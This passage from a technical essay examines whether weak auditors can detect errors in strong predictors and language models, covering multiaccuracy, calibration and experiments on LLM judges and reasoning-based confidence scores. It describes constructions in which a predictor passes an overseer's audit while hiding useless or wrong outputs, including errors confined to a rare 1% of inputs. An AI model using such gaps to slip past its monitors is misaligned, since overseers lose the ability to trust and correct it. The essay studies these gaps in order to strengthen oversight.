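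A predictor that outputs the first sign as its prediction of the last passes every symmetric test c with a tolerance of zero. The average of c(x) · (x₁ − xₙ) is zero because swapping the first and last signs leaves c(x) unchanged but reverses the difference, and both arrangements are equally likely. But the two signs are independent, so the prediction is no better than a random guess. It is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its squared loss is 0.5 × 2² = 2. A predictor that always outputs 0 would have a loss of 1.

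The best symmetric function is the average of all n signs, which has a loss of 1 − 1/n. For 100 signs the loss is 0.99, so no symmetric function gives much information about the label either. The predictor's high loss comes almost entirely from its confidence.

The second sign, the third and so on would also pass, as would the average of any t of these wrong signs, because an average of predictors with zero error on a test also has zero error on it. The average has a loss of 1 + 1/t, which is 1.1 for ten predictors and 1.02 for fifty. Each predictor is the sum of a shared part that symmetric tests can detect and a part that is indistinguishable from noise under these tests. Averaging preserves the shared part and cancels much of the noise. But the average of t wrong signs is still independent of the label, and its loss is lower only because it stays closer to zero.

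### A useless predictor and a good simple rule

In that example, the auditor class contained only weak rules for large n. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that a predictor can pass the audit and still be useless even when the class contains a fairly good rule. The smallest case of their construction has three random signs. The label is 1 if at least two of them are positive and 0 otherwise. The auditor's tests can use only the first two signs. The predictor reverses the third sign before taking the majority.

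| First two signs | Third sign | Label | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| both positive | either | 1 | 1 |
| both negative | either | 0 | 0 |
| one of each | positive | 1 | 0 |
| one of each | negative | 0 | 1 |

Each row covers a quarter of the inputs. The errors in the last two rows have opposite signs, and a test that can't use the third sign can't separate those rows, so the predictor is exactly multiaccurate. Yet the label is 1 for half of the inputs with prediction 1 and for half of those with prediction 0. No rule based on the predictions alone would beat a coin flip, while guessing from the first sign alone would be right 75% of the time.

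Here, a yes-or-no rule's correlation with the labels means the share of inputs it gets right minus the share it gets wrong. The first sign has a correlation of 1/2, and the predictor has a correlation of zero.

It may seem that the auditor fails here only because it lacks an input. But Casacuberta and colleagues prove a similar result for auditors that have every input and lack only computing power. They start with a rule c from the auditor class that outputs 1 and −1 equally often, and a function g that also outputs 1 or −1 and looks like random coin flips to every test in the class. They set

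true rate = 1/2 + c(x)/4 + g(x)/4 and f(x) = 1/2 + c(x)/4 − g(x)/4.

The two differ by g(x)/2, which no test can detect. The rule c again has a correlation of about 1/2 with the labels, and the predictions reveal practically nothing about them. If one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography assumes, then a suitable g exists for any class of efficient tests. The predictor has to compute g, so it needs abilities that the auditor lacks, as is normal when a weak party oversees a strong model.

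In practice, anyone with labelled data would notice that the predictor in the table gets half of its answers wrong. The construction is more worrying when it affects only a few inputs. Suppose a predictor is always right on 99% of inputs and behaves as in the table on the other 1%. It is right 99.5% of the time, and its calibration error over the whole population is only 0.005. It passes the audit with a tolerance of zero, even if the auditor tests the 1% separately.

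### What a pass does guarantee

If some test in the auditor class has a high enough correlation with the labels, a pass does guarantee something. Casacuberta and colleagues show that if the highest correlation of any test is a, and the predictor is multiaccurate with tolerance α, then the correlation between the predictor and the labels is at least

2a − 1 − 2α.

For yes-or-no predictions and a tolerance of zero, we can see this by counting. A rule with a correlation of 0.8 with the labels is right on 90% of inputs. Multiaccuracy implies that the rule has the same correlation with the predictions, so the predictor disagrees with it on exactly 10% of inputs. The predictor can be wrong only where the rule is wrong or where the two disagree, which is at most 20% of inputs. It is therefore right on at least 80%, and its correlation with the labels is at least 0.6. If the rule is right on only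 75% of inputs, the same count allows the predictor to be wrong on half of them, as happens in the table.

The guarantee restates Proposition 1 of Kim and colleagues for the whole population, where the proposition bounds the predictor's average absolute error by α + 1 − a. The new part is the counterexample at a = 1/2, which shows that no cleverer use of the predictions could extend the guarantee to weaker rules.

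A correlation above 1/2 is hard for a simple rule to achieve unless one label is much more common than the other. If 90% of inputs have label 0, then always answering 0 has a correlation of 0.8. The theorem then guarantees only that the predictor is right on 80% of inputs, while the constant answer is right on 90%.

### Why calibration makes such a difference

The guarantee becomes much stronger if the predictor must also be calibrated over the whole population. Casacuberta and colleagues prove that if a predictor satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy with tolerance α, and some rule in the auditor's class has correlation a with the true labels, then rounding the predictions to yes or no gives a correlation of at least a − 4α with those labels. This holds for any a, however small. If the tolerance is 0.01 and the rule is right on 75% of inputs, the rounded predictor is right on at least 73%.

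The proof uses calibration to show that a predictor can be useless only if it nearly always outputs about 1/2. Among inputs with a calibrated prediction of 0.8, for example, answering yes is right 80% of the time, and predictions further from 1/2 are more informative about the labels. The proof uses multiaccuracy to rule out a useless predictor whenever some test correlates with the labels. The test must then correlate with the predictions too, which is impossible if they are always 1/2.

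Calibrating once, after the predictor has passed the audit, is not enough. In the example with three signs, half the inputs at each prediction have label 1, so calibration replaces both predictions with 1/2. The resulting constant fails the audit because the first two signs each have a correlation of magnitude 1/4 with its residuals. Correcting for both signs gives a calibrated and multiaccurate predictor that outputs 1, 1/2 or 0 when two, one or none of them are positive. The algorithm for calibrated multiaccuracy therefore calls the auditor again after every recalibration.

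The next table compares the predictors in this example. A prediction of 1/2 counts as right half the time, and squared losses are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Predictor | Right | Squared loss | Multiaccurate | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverses the third sign | 50% | 0.5 | yes | no |
| Always outputs 1/2 | 50% | 0.25 | no | yes |
| Uses only the first two signs | 75% | 0.125 | yes | yes |
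| Uses all three signs correctly | 100% | 0 | yes | yes |

The last two rows show that the audit can't distinguish a perfect predictor from one that is wrong a quarter of the time, and calibration does not fix this. Calibrated multiaccuracy guarantees only that the predictor roughly matches the best test in the auditor class, and someone with a good enough learner for that class could have found a comparable rule without the predictor.

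An auditor with more information could distinguish the two. Dwork and colleagues note that even a detailed description of each person may lack the relevant facts. For example, a genome identifies almost everyone uniquely but doesn't determine whether they can repay a loan. People can sometimes supply the missing information easily, and the audit can then continue with richer tests. The earlier limit of 1/α² corrections still holds, however often the description changes.

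### The price of adding calibration

Checking the calibration of a fixed predictor takes fairly few labels because it doesn't involve a search over groups. With 2,000 labels split into 20 bins of 100, chance alone produces an average discrepancy of at most about 0.04. The predictor that reverses the third sign has a discrepancy of 0.5, so a few dozen labels would be enough to detect it.

Learning a new predictor that satisfies both conditions takes more data. Before *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, the best known methods for classes of moderate size needed about as many labels as multicalibration, so it wasn't clear that the weaker condition saved any data at all. The rates given earlier show that it does. For a class of a million tests and a tolerance of 0.01, the full bounds give the following numbers of labels, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

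| Guarantee | Labels |
|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | 140,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomised predictor | 240,000 |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, deterministic predictor | 660,000 |
| Multicalibration | 1,140,000 |

The randomised predictor needs fewer labels because of how it rounds its scores. Calibration is easier to ensure if the predictor uses only a limited number of values, because each value then has more labels. With m values and n labels, the sampling error is about √(m/n). Ordinary rounding adds an error of about 1/m, and the best choice of m gives a total error of about n^(−1/3). The randomised method instead rounds a score of 0.73 to 0.7 with probability 70% and to 0.8 with probability 30%. This keeps the average score the same, so multiaccuracy still holds. With a well-chosen grid, most of the calibration errors at neighbouring values cancel, so rounding adds only about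 1/m². The total error falls to about n^(−2/5), which with 100,000 labels is about 0.010 instead of 0.022.

Some users won't accept a predictor that can give the same person two different scores, but the known construction for a deterministic one can take exponential time. The saving over multicalibration shrinks as the auditor class grows, and disappears when the logarithm of the number of tests reaches about 1/α, where α is the tolerance. Linear functions of a hundred features are already about that rich when α is 0.01. For an auditor like that, the main reason to settle for calibrated multiaccuracy is that it takes less computation.

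### One fixed model or new ones on demand

The negative results are about what anyone can extract from a single predictor. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* proves that much more is possible with repeated access to a procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a predictor guaranteed only to be multiaccurate for them. Even if the procedure always returns the least helpful such predictor, calling it repeatedly with suitably altered labels produces a predictor whose average absolute error is within ε of the best in the auditor class.

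This takes on the order of 1/ε⁵ calls, each with a tolerance of about ε². The reverse direction is the auditing loop described earlier, which needs about 1/ε² calls to an agnostic learner. Agnostic learning and multiaccuracy are therefore equally hard, up to polynomial factors.

The method prevents the procedure from repeating itself. In the example with n random signs, suppose the first predictor outputs the first sign. The next predictor must then be multiaccurate separately on inputs whose first sign is +1 and on those whose first sign is −1. The first sign no longer qualifies, because among inputs where it is +1, it always predicts +1, but the labels there average zero. The procedure can return the second sign instead, and then others, but within O(n) rounds it must return a predictor that depends on the last sign.

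In general, each round works as follows, with predictions again between −1 and 1.

1. Average the predictors received so far, giving the later ones slightly more weight.
2. Divide the average by ε and cut it off at −1 and 1, so that even a slight leaning becomes a definite answer. Sort the inputs into groups by the result.
3. Obtain a new predictor that is multiaccurate within each group, and add it to the average.

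After about 1/ε² rounds, the final predictor is an average of the results from step 2.

The procedure only guarantees multiaccuracy over the whole population, so step 3 has to focus it on one group. We keep the real labels inside the group and replace each label outside it with one drawn from the procedure's previous predictor. Outside the group, the new predictor then only has to match the previous one. When we average the predictors from T such calls, the differences between successive predictors cancel except for the first and last terms, so inputs outside the group contribute an error of at most about 1/T. One round takes about 1/ε³ calls. The idea of splitting the inputs into groups came from an OpenAI model, ChatGPT-5.6 Sol. Its first version of the main algorithm needed exponentially many calls, which it fixed after further prompting.

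The theorem partly rebuts the claim that passing proves little. If a training procedure can produce a passing predictor for any labels we give it, we can use it to match the best test in the class, so the procedure must be powerful enough to learn. Known limits on agnostic learning therefore apply to multiaccuracy too. But this is evidence about the procedure, not about a single model that passes once.

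An overseer also cannot get the same benefit by sending more queries to a fixed model, because the method requires training new predictors on altered labels. A developer could do this in principle, but for ε = 0.1 it would take on the order of 100,000 training runs, which is infeasible for a large model. Someone with only a fixed model can still correct its outputs by alternating between the auditor and recalibration until neither finds anything to correct. The resulting predictor will do about as well as the best test in the auditor class, even if the original model was no better than a coin flip.

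## Whether language models' errors are visible to a small auditor

An auditor can correct only the errors that correlate with its features. In the experiments with faces and census records, it was fairly clear which features might matter. A language model answers questions on any subject in free text, so it is much less clear which features would reveal its mistakes, or whether a small auditor could compute them.

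### From answers to scores

The audit needs a number between 0 and 1, but a language model produces text, so researchers audit a score attached to the text. The input x is a question together with the model's answer, the label y is 1 if the answer is correct, and the predictor f(x) is the estimated probability that it is correct. The label can also record whether a response is safe, or whether people prefer it to another response.

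One common way to get a score is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and compare the probabilities of the replies "True" and "False". If "True" has probability 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Another way is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works even if a company provides only the text of the replies.

The groups are harder to obtain, because text has no column for age or sex. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) proposed two ways to form them. The first is to cluster prompts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes so that similar texts get similar lists. The second is to have a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each prompt, such as whether it is ambiguous or involves mathematics. These questions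 give groups that people can understand, but they require extra calls to a model every time the score is used.

Detommaso and colleagues tested four models with at most 13 billion parameters on six sets of questions. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, their group-based method lowered the average squared loss from 0.305 to 0.225. A variant of Platt scaling that ignores groups lowered it to 0.228, so using groups accounted for only about 0.003 of the 0.080 reduction. The original multicalibration algorithm overfitted and did worse than the Platt scaling variant on all six sets.

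The results on MathQA, a set of mathematics problems, are even less impressive. Nearly every method ended with a loss of about 0.173, and the corrected scores classified answers as right or wrong with 77.8% accuracy. Giving every answer a 22.2% chance of being correct would have produced the same figures, since 0.222 × 0.778 = 0.173. The correction seems to reflect only the models' low overall accuracy on these problems.

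In *Cost-Effective Hallucination Detection for LLMs*, Valentin, Fu and colleagues (2024) also corrected scores on clusters of embeddings, using models up to Mixtral-8x7B, to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. No single score worked best on all four of their datasets, and more capable models generally produced better scores. A small auditor needs a starting score to correct, and the quality of that score evidently matters a great deal.

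These early experiments showed that the scores were badly wrong, but gave little evidence that the errors formed groups. Two papers from 2026 provide much better evidence.

### Auditing a language model that judges answers

Developers often ask a language model to judge which of two answers people would prefer, because collecting human opinions is slow and expensive. Such judges have known biases and may favour the answer in a certain position, the longer answer, or an answer from their own model family. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as a calibration error within a group. If a judge is 80% confident in the longer answer and people prefer it only 65% of the time, the mean residual is 0.15.

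The main judge in its experiments is Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta with 30 billion parameters. The correction method, CaLLM, works as follows.

1. Ask the judge how confident it is that people would prefer the first answer.
2. Take an embedding of each answer from the judge's last layer and subtract one from the other. This removes what the answers have in common.
3. Compress the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers.
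4. Give these numbers and the judge's confidence to MCGrad, the boosted-tree auditor described earlier, and train it on human preferences.

The trees' inputs do not include which answer is longer or which model wrote each answer. The experiments used five datasets with between 709 and about 74,000 comparisons. In each of five rounds, the trees were trained on four-fifths of a dataset and tested on the remaining fifth.

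The error measures the judge's bias within a group. It is the largest sum of residuals over any consecutive stretch of the group's comparisons, sorted by the judge's confidence, divided by the number of comparisons in the group. If the judge's confidence is 0.16 too high throughout a group, the error is 16%. The table shows each method's median reduction in the worst group's error across the datasets. The medians in the last column were calculated from the published results for each dataset.

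| Bias | CaLLM | Best rival designed for judges | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 64% | 36% | 57% |
| Length | 60% | 22% | 21% |
| Model family | 46% | 31% | 37% |

Compared with five results for the raw judge and rival methods designed for judges, CaLLM had the lowest error in 11 of 14 combinations of dataset and bias. But Platt scaling achieved most of the same reduction for position and family bias, even though it has no information about either. Much of the apparent bias was probably general overconfidence. On the dataset of 53,800 chatbot comparisons, the raw judge's error was 16.1% for position, 16.2% for length and 16.1% for family, which suggests a single underlying fault.

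On the largest dataset, which consists of safety-related prompts, CaLLM reduced the error for length from 22.5% to 5.6%, whereas Platt scaling reduced it only to 18.6%. This is the best evidence in the paper that a simple learner can find a specific pattern in a language model's errors without anyone describing it. But CaLLM needed a lot of data to do this. On the smallest dataset, it reduced the error for length only from 16.2% to 13.5% and barely changed the error for family.

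The corrected judge also agreed with people about 4.6 percentage points more often on average. On RewardBench, a standard test for such judges, accuracy rose from 86% to 93%. Platt scaling alone raised average accuracy by one to two points.

A theorem in the paper shows when such gains should occur. Accuracy changes only where the correction moves the confidence across 50%, reversing the decision. Suppose it reverses 10% of decisions, and the corrected confidence in the new choices averages 65%. If that average matches how often the new choices are correct, accuracy rises by 0.10 × (0.65 − 0.35) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. The theorem guarantees slightly less because it subtracts an allowance for the remaining calibration error.

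It is less clear that CaLLM gets these gains by correcting biases. On the largest dataset, the trees learned from about 59,000 human preferences, far more than the 855 labelled faces used in the 2018 audit. That much data could teach them a good deal about which answers people like, regardless of the judge's faults. Comparing CaLLM with trees trained on the embeddings alone, without the judge's confidence, would help separate the two effects.

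### Errors that the representation misses

The trees take only a short list of numbers as input, but the biases concern the original text, so some bias can remain. *A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* gives an upper bound on this remaining bias.

Consider one group and one band of scores, such as comparisons where the judge is 70–80% confident. We try to predict two things from the representation: the judge's error, meaning the gap between its confidence and the true rate, and whether a comparison belongs to the group. Let λ be the typical size of the part of the error that we can't predict, and φ the typical size of the part of group membership that we can't predict. (Both are root mean squares.) If the auditor has removed every error that the representation reveals, then

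remaining bias in the group ≤ λ · φ / p,

where p is the group's share of the comparisons in that band. The full bound has two more terms for an imperfect auditor. One allows for calibration errors within its tolerance. The other allows for errors that the representation reveals but the auditor's functions don't capture.

The product appears because bias in a group is a correlation between the error and group membership. If the representation fully determines group membership, φ is zero and the auditor can correct predictions for the group directly. If it fully determines the error, λ is zero and the auditor can correct the error without identifying the group. Harm can persist only if the representation fully determines neither.

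Suppose the judge gives 50% to every comparison. People prefer the first answer 90% of the time in a fifth of the comparisons and 40% of the time in the rest, and the representation contains no information about which group a comparison belongs to. The judge is calibrated overall, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, and the auditor finds no error. Here λ is 0.2 and φ is 0.4, so the bound is 0.2 × 0.4 / 0.2 = 0.4, which equals the judge's error in the smaller group. The paper proves that this can happen for groups of any size, so a better auditor working on the same representation could not remove the term.

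On the safety-related prompts, trees could not predict a comparison's position group from the representation better than chance. CaLLM still reduced the error for position from 12.3% to 2.8%. The theorem allows errors to be visible even when the group is not, but there is also a simpler explanation, since Platt scaling alone had already reduced the error to 5.3%.

Someone who suspects a particular bias can give the trees group membership as an extra feature. This makes φ zero, so the bound reduces to the auditor's tolerance divided by the share of comparisons that are in both the group and the band. In the experiments with the 30-billion-parameter judge, adding group membership lowered the error for every bias on every dataset. The error fell most for length, from 5.6% to 2.8% on the safety-related prompts and from 7.5% to 4.0% on a dataset of 10,200 chatbot comparisons. It fell only slightly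 for family.

The size of the effect for length is a little surprising, because trees could already predict from the representation which answer was longer with about 92% accuracy. Perhaps they needed many splits to approximate what the new feature provides exactly. Adding an explicit feature for a group can help a lot even when the group is already fairly visible in the embeddings.

An overseer can't calculate λ or φ for a bias that nobody has thought of, so the bound explains where errors could go undetected but doesn't rule them out. To look for such biases, the paper divides the embeddings into 1,000 groups and measures the error in the worst one. CaLLM reduced this error by a median of 52%, compared with 25% for the best rival. That is encouraging, but because the groups were made from the embeddings, the test could not have revealed an error that leaves no trace in the embeddings.

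### Errors that show in the reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives an auditor another source of features. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) show in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* how much a correction based only on topics can miss. They looked at answers to computer security questions by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. Among answers with a corrected score between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% were right, so the scores looked accurate.

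In some of these cases, the model seriously considered more than one answer in its reasoning. It was right in only 50.0% of them, compared with 90.6% of the rest, although the average score was about 76% in both sets. The mean residuals, about +0.26 and −0.14, nearly cancelled. This is the same problem as in the group whose scores of 0.9 and 0.5 were swapped, except that here the missing feature was in the reasoning.

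Judging by the figures, the example contains only about 87 answers, 34 of them from cases where the model considered several possibilities. The gap is still more than four standard errors. But Fedorova and colleagues presumably chose a striking case from many combinations of topic, score and question, so the overall results are better evidence.

Ten yes-or-no questions about the language model's reasoning each defined one group. The questions included whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty, corrected an earlier claim or checked a step independently. Gemma4-31B, an open model with 31 billion parameters, answered them using only the reasoning, without the original question or the correct answer.

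The table shows squared loss on held-out questions from two multiple-choice benchmarks (MMLU and MMLU-Pro) and two short-answer benchmarks (TriviaQA and PopQA). The last four rows differ only in who or what supplied the information about the reasoning.

| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Calibration without groups | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
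| Topics only | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Topics and reasoning, word counts | 0.118 | 0.148 | 0.171 | 0.113 |
| Topics and reasoning, 4B model | 0.124 | 0.155 | 0.178 | 0.109 |
| Topics and reasoning, 8B model | 0.121 | 0.149 | 0.170 | 0.108 |
| Topics and reasoning, 31B model | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

When the largest model answered the questions, adding the reasoning groups lowered the loss by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with topics alone. Calibration on topics stayed about the same. But calibration without any groups again accounted for most of the total improvement (65% to 86%).

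The starting score was also very weak. Qwen3-8B answered 83.3% of the MMLU questions correctly, so a constant score of 0.833 would have had a loss of 0.139. After calibration without groups, the model's own score did hardly any better, with a loss of 0.137. On MMLU-Pro, the losses were 0.186 for a constant score and 0.184 for the model's. Almost everything useful in the final score on these two benchmarks came from the groups.

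One reason may be that the score came from a separate call that gave the model the question and its answer but not its reasoning. The auditor therefore had information that the predictor lacked, which helps it even against a well-trained predictor. Fedorova and colleagues considered giving the reasoning to the scorer instead, but preferred groups because these can be added to any existing score while keeping the guarantee for topics. A scorer given the reasoning might well have left fewer errors for the auditor to find.

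The reasoning groups have an advantage over topics because signs of trouble seem to mean similar things across subjects. When Fedorova and colleagues learned corrections on MMLU and applied them to TriviaQA, the loss was 0.184 with reasoning groups alone and 0.272 with topics alone. But corrections learned on PopQA, where Qwen3-8B answered only 21% of questions correctly, made its scores on MMLU slightly worse than no correction, even with reasoning groups alone.

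Adding groups can also make the predictor worse, even when the data don't change. Take three equally common types of answer that are correct 100%, 0% and 60% of the time, with scores of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. An algorithm that may adjust only the first two types corrects both exactly. If it may also adjust all three types together, the first step that reduces error most is to raise all scores of 0.2 to 0.8. All three types then have the same score, so the predictor can't tell them apart, and with a loose enough tolerance the algorithm stops there. Fedorova and colleagues use a case like this to show that informative groups don't guarantee a better predictor, so one has to check the result on held-out data.

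Results on safety were weaker. Fedorova and colleagues had Qwen3-8B judge whether other systems' responses in the BeaverTails dataset were unsafe. The original ten questions about its reasoning lowered the loss only from 0.107 to 0.106 compared with topics alone. Five extra questions about safety, such as whether the reasoning describes a concrete way the response could cause harm, lowered it to 0.102, but the calibration error in the worst topic rose. Questions that help detect factual mistakes may not work for the judgments an overseer cares about most.

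Correcting a score also doesn't correct the answer. In the computer security example, a perfect correction would lower the score to 50% for 34 answers and raise it to about 91% for the other 53, but the same 22 answers would still be wrong. A company could use the new scores to attach warnings or withhold doubtful answers, which is what Fedorova and colleagues have in mind. The judge's case is easier because there are only two choices, so a corrected score below 50% implies that the other choice is better. But knowing that an essay or a computer program is probably faulty doesn't tell anyone how to fix it.

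### Who supplies the features

The learners that compute the corrections in these experiments are tiny compared with the models they correct, but their features come from language models, which it seems fair to count as part of the auditor. In CaLLM's main test, the features come from the judge itself, so the trees benefit from all 30 billion of its parameters. Whether small auditors can find the errors of strong models therefore depends partly on how well the method works with features from a smaller model.

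*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* tests this by replacing the judge's embeddings with those of Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a separate model a fiftieth of the judge's size. The error for position and family stayed about the same on nearly every dataset, but the error for length rose on all five, for instance from 5.2% to 7.9% on RewardBench. Most of the gain in accuracy remained, with 91.1% on RewardBench compared with 92.7% for the judge's own embeddings. In 10 of 14 cases, the smaller version still had a lower error than the best competing method designed for judges.

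Naming the biases made up for the small model's weaker embeddings, and the error for length on the safety-related prompts was 2.4% with its embeddings and 2.8% with the judge's. This is probably the most favourable result for small auditors in these papers. If an overseer has plenty of labels and knows which biases to suspect, a model a fiftieth of the judge's size can supply the remaining features.

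The 2018 face experiments raised the suspicion that an auditor using a predictor's own features might miss what the predictor misses. In this comparison, the judge's own features were at least as good for most purposes and clearly better for length. That may be because length is easy to read from the judge's activations even when the judge gives it too much weight. The result provides little evidence about information that those activations don't contain.

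In the reasoning experiments, the auditor, which answered the ten questions, had almost four times as many parameters as the model under audit. The improvement over topics alone fell to between 2% and 5% when a 4-billion-parameter model answered the questions instead, and it was between 5% and 9% when Qwen3-8B answered them about its own reasoning. An overseer whose auditor is much weaker than the predictor should therefore expect a smaller improvement than the headline figures.

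Yet the word counts did surprisingly well. They consist of the length of the reasoning and the frequency of phrases such as "perhaps", "however" and "I think", which a few lines of code can extract. On three of the four benchmarks they lowered the loss by between 7% and 9% compared with topics alone, more than the 4-billion-parameter model did. An auditor can therefore detect some of a language model's errors without understanding the text. This may not remain true, because a more capable model might make its remaining mistakes after long, confident reasoning that contains no hesitant phrases to count.

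None of these papers audits a frontier model. CaLLM used judges with 7 and 30 billion parameters, the reasoning experiments used one model with 8 billion, and the 2024 experiments used models that are now very weak by comparison. CaLLM's two judges provide weak evidence about the effect of scale. On the chatbot comparisons, the raw error for position was 41% for the smaller judge and 16% for the larger one, and CaLLM reduced these to 6.8% and 3.7%. The larger judge had less to correct, as one would expect if better models leave fewer simple errors, but the auditor still found plenty. With only two judges from different companies, we can't attribute the difference to size. A more informative experiment would apply the same auditor to a series of increasingly capable models and measure what share of their avoidable loss it removes after ordinary calibration.

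## What the audit needs from its labels

The auditors described so far had little computing power, but they were given correct labels. In the experiments with language models, most labels came from answer keys or from the preferences that the judge was meant to predict. The overseer of a very capable model may have neither. If nobody can reliably tell whether a drug design or a large program is correct, the audit labels have to be best guesses from people or a weaker model.

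### How a bias in the labels reaches the predictor

Let p(x) be the true rate at x. Suppose the recorded labels y′ equal 1 at the rate p(x) + b(x), where b(x) is the labellers' bias. The auditor then measures

E[c(x) · (f(x) − y′)] = E[c(x) · (f(x) − p(x))] − E[c(x) · b(x)].

The first term on the right is the predictor's real error on the test c. If the predictor passes, the left side lies between −α and α for every test, so the predictor's real error on each test is within α of the average of c(x) · b(x), which is the error that comes from the labellers.

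Suppose 90% of a group truly have label 1 and the predictor outputs 0.90 for all of them, but the labellers mark only 80% as 1. The audit estimates that the predictor is too high by 0.10 and lowers a correct prediction to 0.80. The squared loss in the group falls from 0.17 to 0.16 on the recorded labels but rises from 0.09 to 0.10 on the true labels. Collecting more labels with the same bias only makes the wrong estimate more precise.

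Labelling mistakes do no such harm if they balance out within every group that the auditor tests. Suppose the group has 900 members whose true label is 1 and 100 whose true label is 0. If the labellers mislabel 50 of each, the recorded rate is still 90%. But random mistakes may not balance. Flipping each label with probability 10% would lower the recorded rate to about 82%, because there are nine times as many ones as zeros to flip.

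### Labels from people who trust the model

People who judge a model that is more accurate than they are are likely to make mistakes that depend on its output. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four difficult two-choice questions each, on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. The participants could question GPT-3.5, which had answered 75% of the questions correctly, and they knew it was usually but not always right. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's.

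GPT-3.5's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants sided with it in 120 of them, or 62.5%. Given their overall accuracy, they must have accepted about 82% of its correct answers. Participants therefore marked the model right about 77% of the time, close to the actual 75%, but their judgments would be far less useful as labels for comparing groups. With the same error rates, a topic on which the model is right 95% of the time would be recorded at 81%, and one on which it is right 55% of the time at 73%. An audit using these labels would move accurate scores of 0.95 and 0.55 to 0.81 and 0.73, removing four-fifths of the difference between them.

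In a second experiment, people checked GPT-4's answers by searching online and became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but did not significantly raise their overall accuracy. Both models are very weak by current standards, and the participants were not experts.

If the labellers' error rates are known, replacing each recorded label y′ with (y′ − u) / (v − u) removes the bias from the average, where u is the share of true 0s that they mark as 1 and v is the share of true 1s that they mark as 1. In the example, u is 0.625 and v is about 0.821, so the recorded rate of 0.811 becomes (0.811 − 0.625) / 0.196 = 0.95. But dividing by 0.196 also makes the sampling noise about five times as large, so the same precision takes about 26 times as many labels.

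Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, estimate u and v without any true labels. If three annotators label the same examples and err independently, one can calculate how often each errs from the pattern of their agreement. Two annotators are enough if one can also compare low-scoring and high-scoring examples with different true rates. They tested this with simulated annotators on four tabular datasets. The table gives the calibration error, measured with the original labels and averaged over six types of model, before and after replacing the scores in each bin with the average label in that bin.

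| Dataset | Original model | Average of the raw annotations | Corrected annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.066 | 0.092 | 0.008 |
| Credit default | 0.084 | 0.091 | 0.015 |
| Mortgages | 0.064 | 0.114 | 0.008 |
| Medical visits | 0.107 | 0.106 | 0.024 |

Recalibrating on the raw annotations made the model worse on three of the four datasets. The same thing happened with real human labels for photographs of animals and vehicles. Fitting the scores to the average human label cut the apparent calibration error from 0.028 to 0.005 but increased the error against the benchmark's reference labels.

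The correction assumes that each annotator's error rates depend only on the true label, and that annotators err independently once the true label is fixed. Neither assumption is plausible when everyone is judging the same persuasive answer. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) shows that agreement among annotators cannot reveal a mistake they all share, because adding any function to the truth and subtracting it from every annotator's error leaves all the labels unchanged. An overseer who knows less than the model would therefore need some true labels to estimate the shared error.

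### How many labels a rare failure takes

Correct labels may still be too few. Suppose the predictor is off by b on average in a group that makes up a share g of the population. A sample of n labels contains about g·n members of the group, and the standard error of their mean residual is at most 0.5/√(g·n). Setting b equal to two standard errors gives

n = 1 / (g · b²).

Detecting an error of 0.1 in a group that makes up 1% of the data takes 10,000 labels. Detecting an error of 0.5 in a group that makes up 0.01% takes 40,000, of which about four would come from the group. Even the largest dataset used for CaLLM, with some 59,000 human preferences for training, would contain about six examples from such a group. With enough labels, an ordinary multiaccuracy audit with a tolerance of 0.01 would still pass the predictor, because the test's correlation with the residual would be 0.0001 × 0.5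 = 0.00005, which is 200 times smaller than the tolerance.

These figures assume that the auditor already knows which group to check. Among a million groups without errors, about 45,000 would exceed two standard errors by chance. Raising the threshold to five standard errors brings the expected number of false alarms below one but takes 6.25 times as many labels, or 62,500 for the group of 1%. The formula somewhat overestimates the labels needed for confident predictions, because their residuals vary less. For example, if a predictor gives four people a 99% chance of having label 1 and two of them have label 0, something is almost certainly wrong.

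An overseer who suspects that the predictor errs on a particular group can label only that group's members. This reduces the 10,000 labels to 100, provided that unlabelled inputs are easy to obtain and the group's members are easy to recognise.

When the rare event is a harmful output, researchers can also make it more common on purpose. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws responses from an unsafe version of the model and reweights them. If the unsafe version is 100 times as likely as the original to produce a response, that response counts as a hundredth of a case. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, and it needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than drawing from the original model. However, it estimates the risk for a given prompt, so someone still has to think of the prompt. It also needs a judge to recognise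 harmful responses, so biased labels are still a problem.

### Missing labels and missing groups

Sometimes the available labels are correct but incomplete. For example, a bank may have a list of confirmed frauds and a large pile of transactions that nobody has checked. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to audit a predictor with such data. The audit needs the average of c(x) · y over the population, which equals the overall share of positives times the average of c(x) among the positives. The average of c(x) · f(x) can be computed from the unchecked cases.

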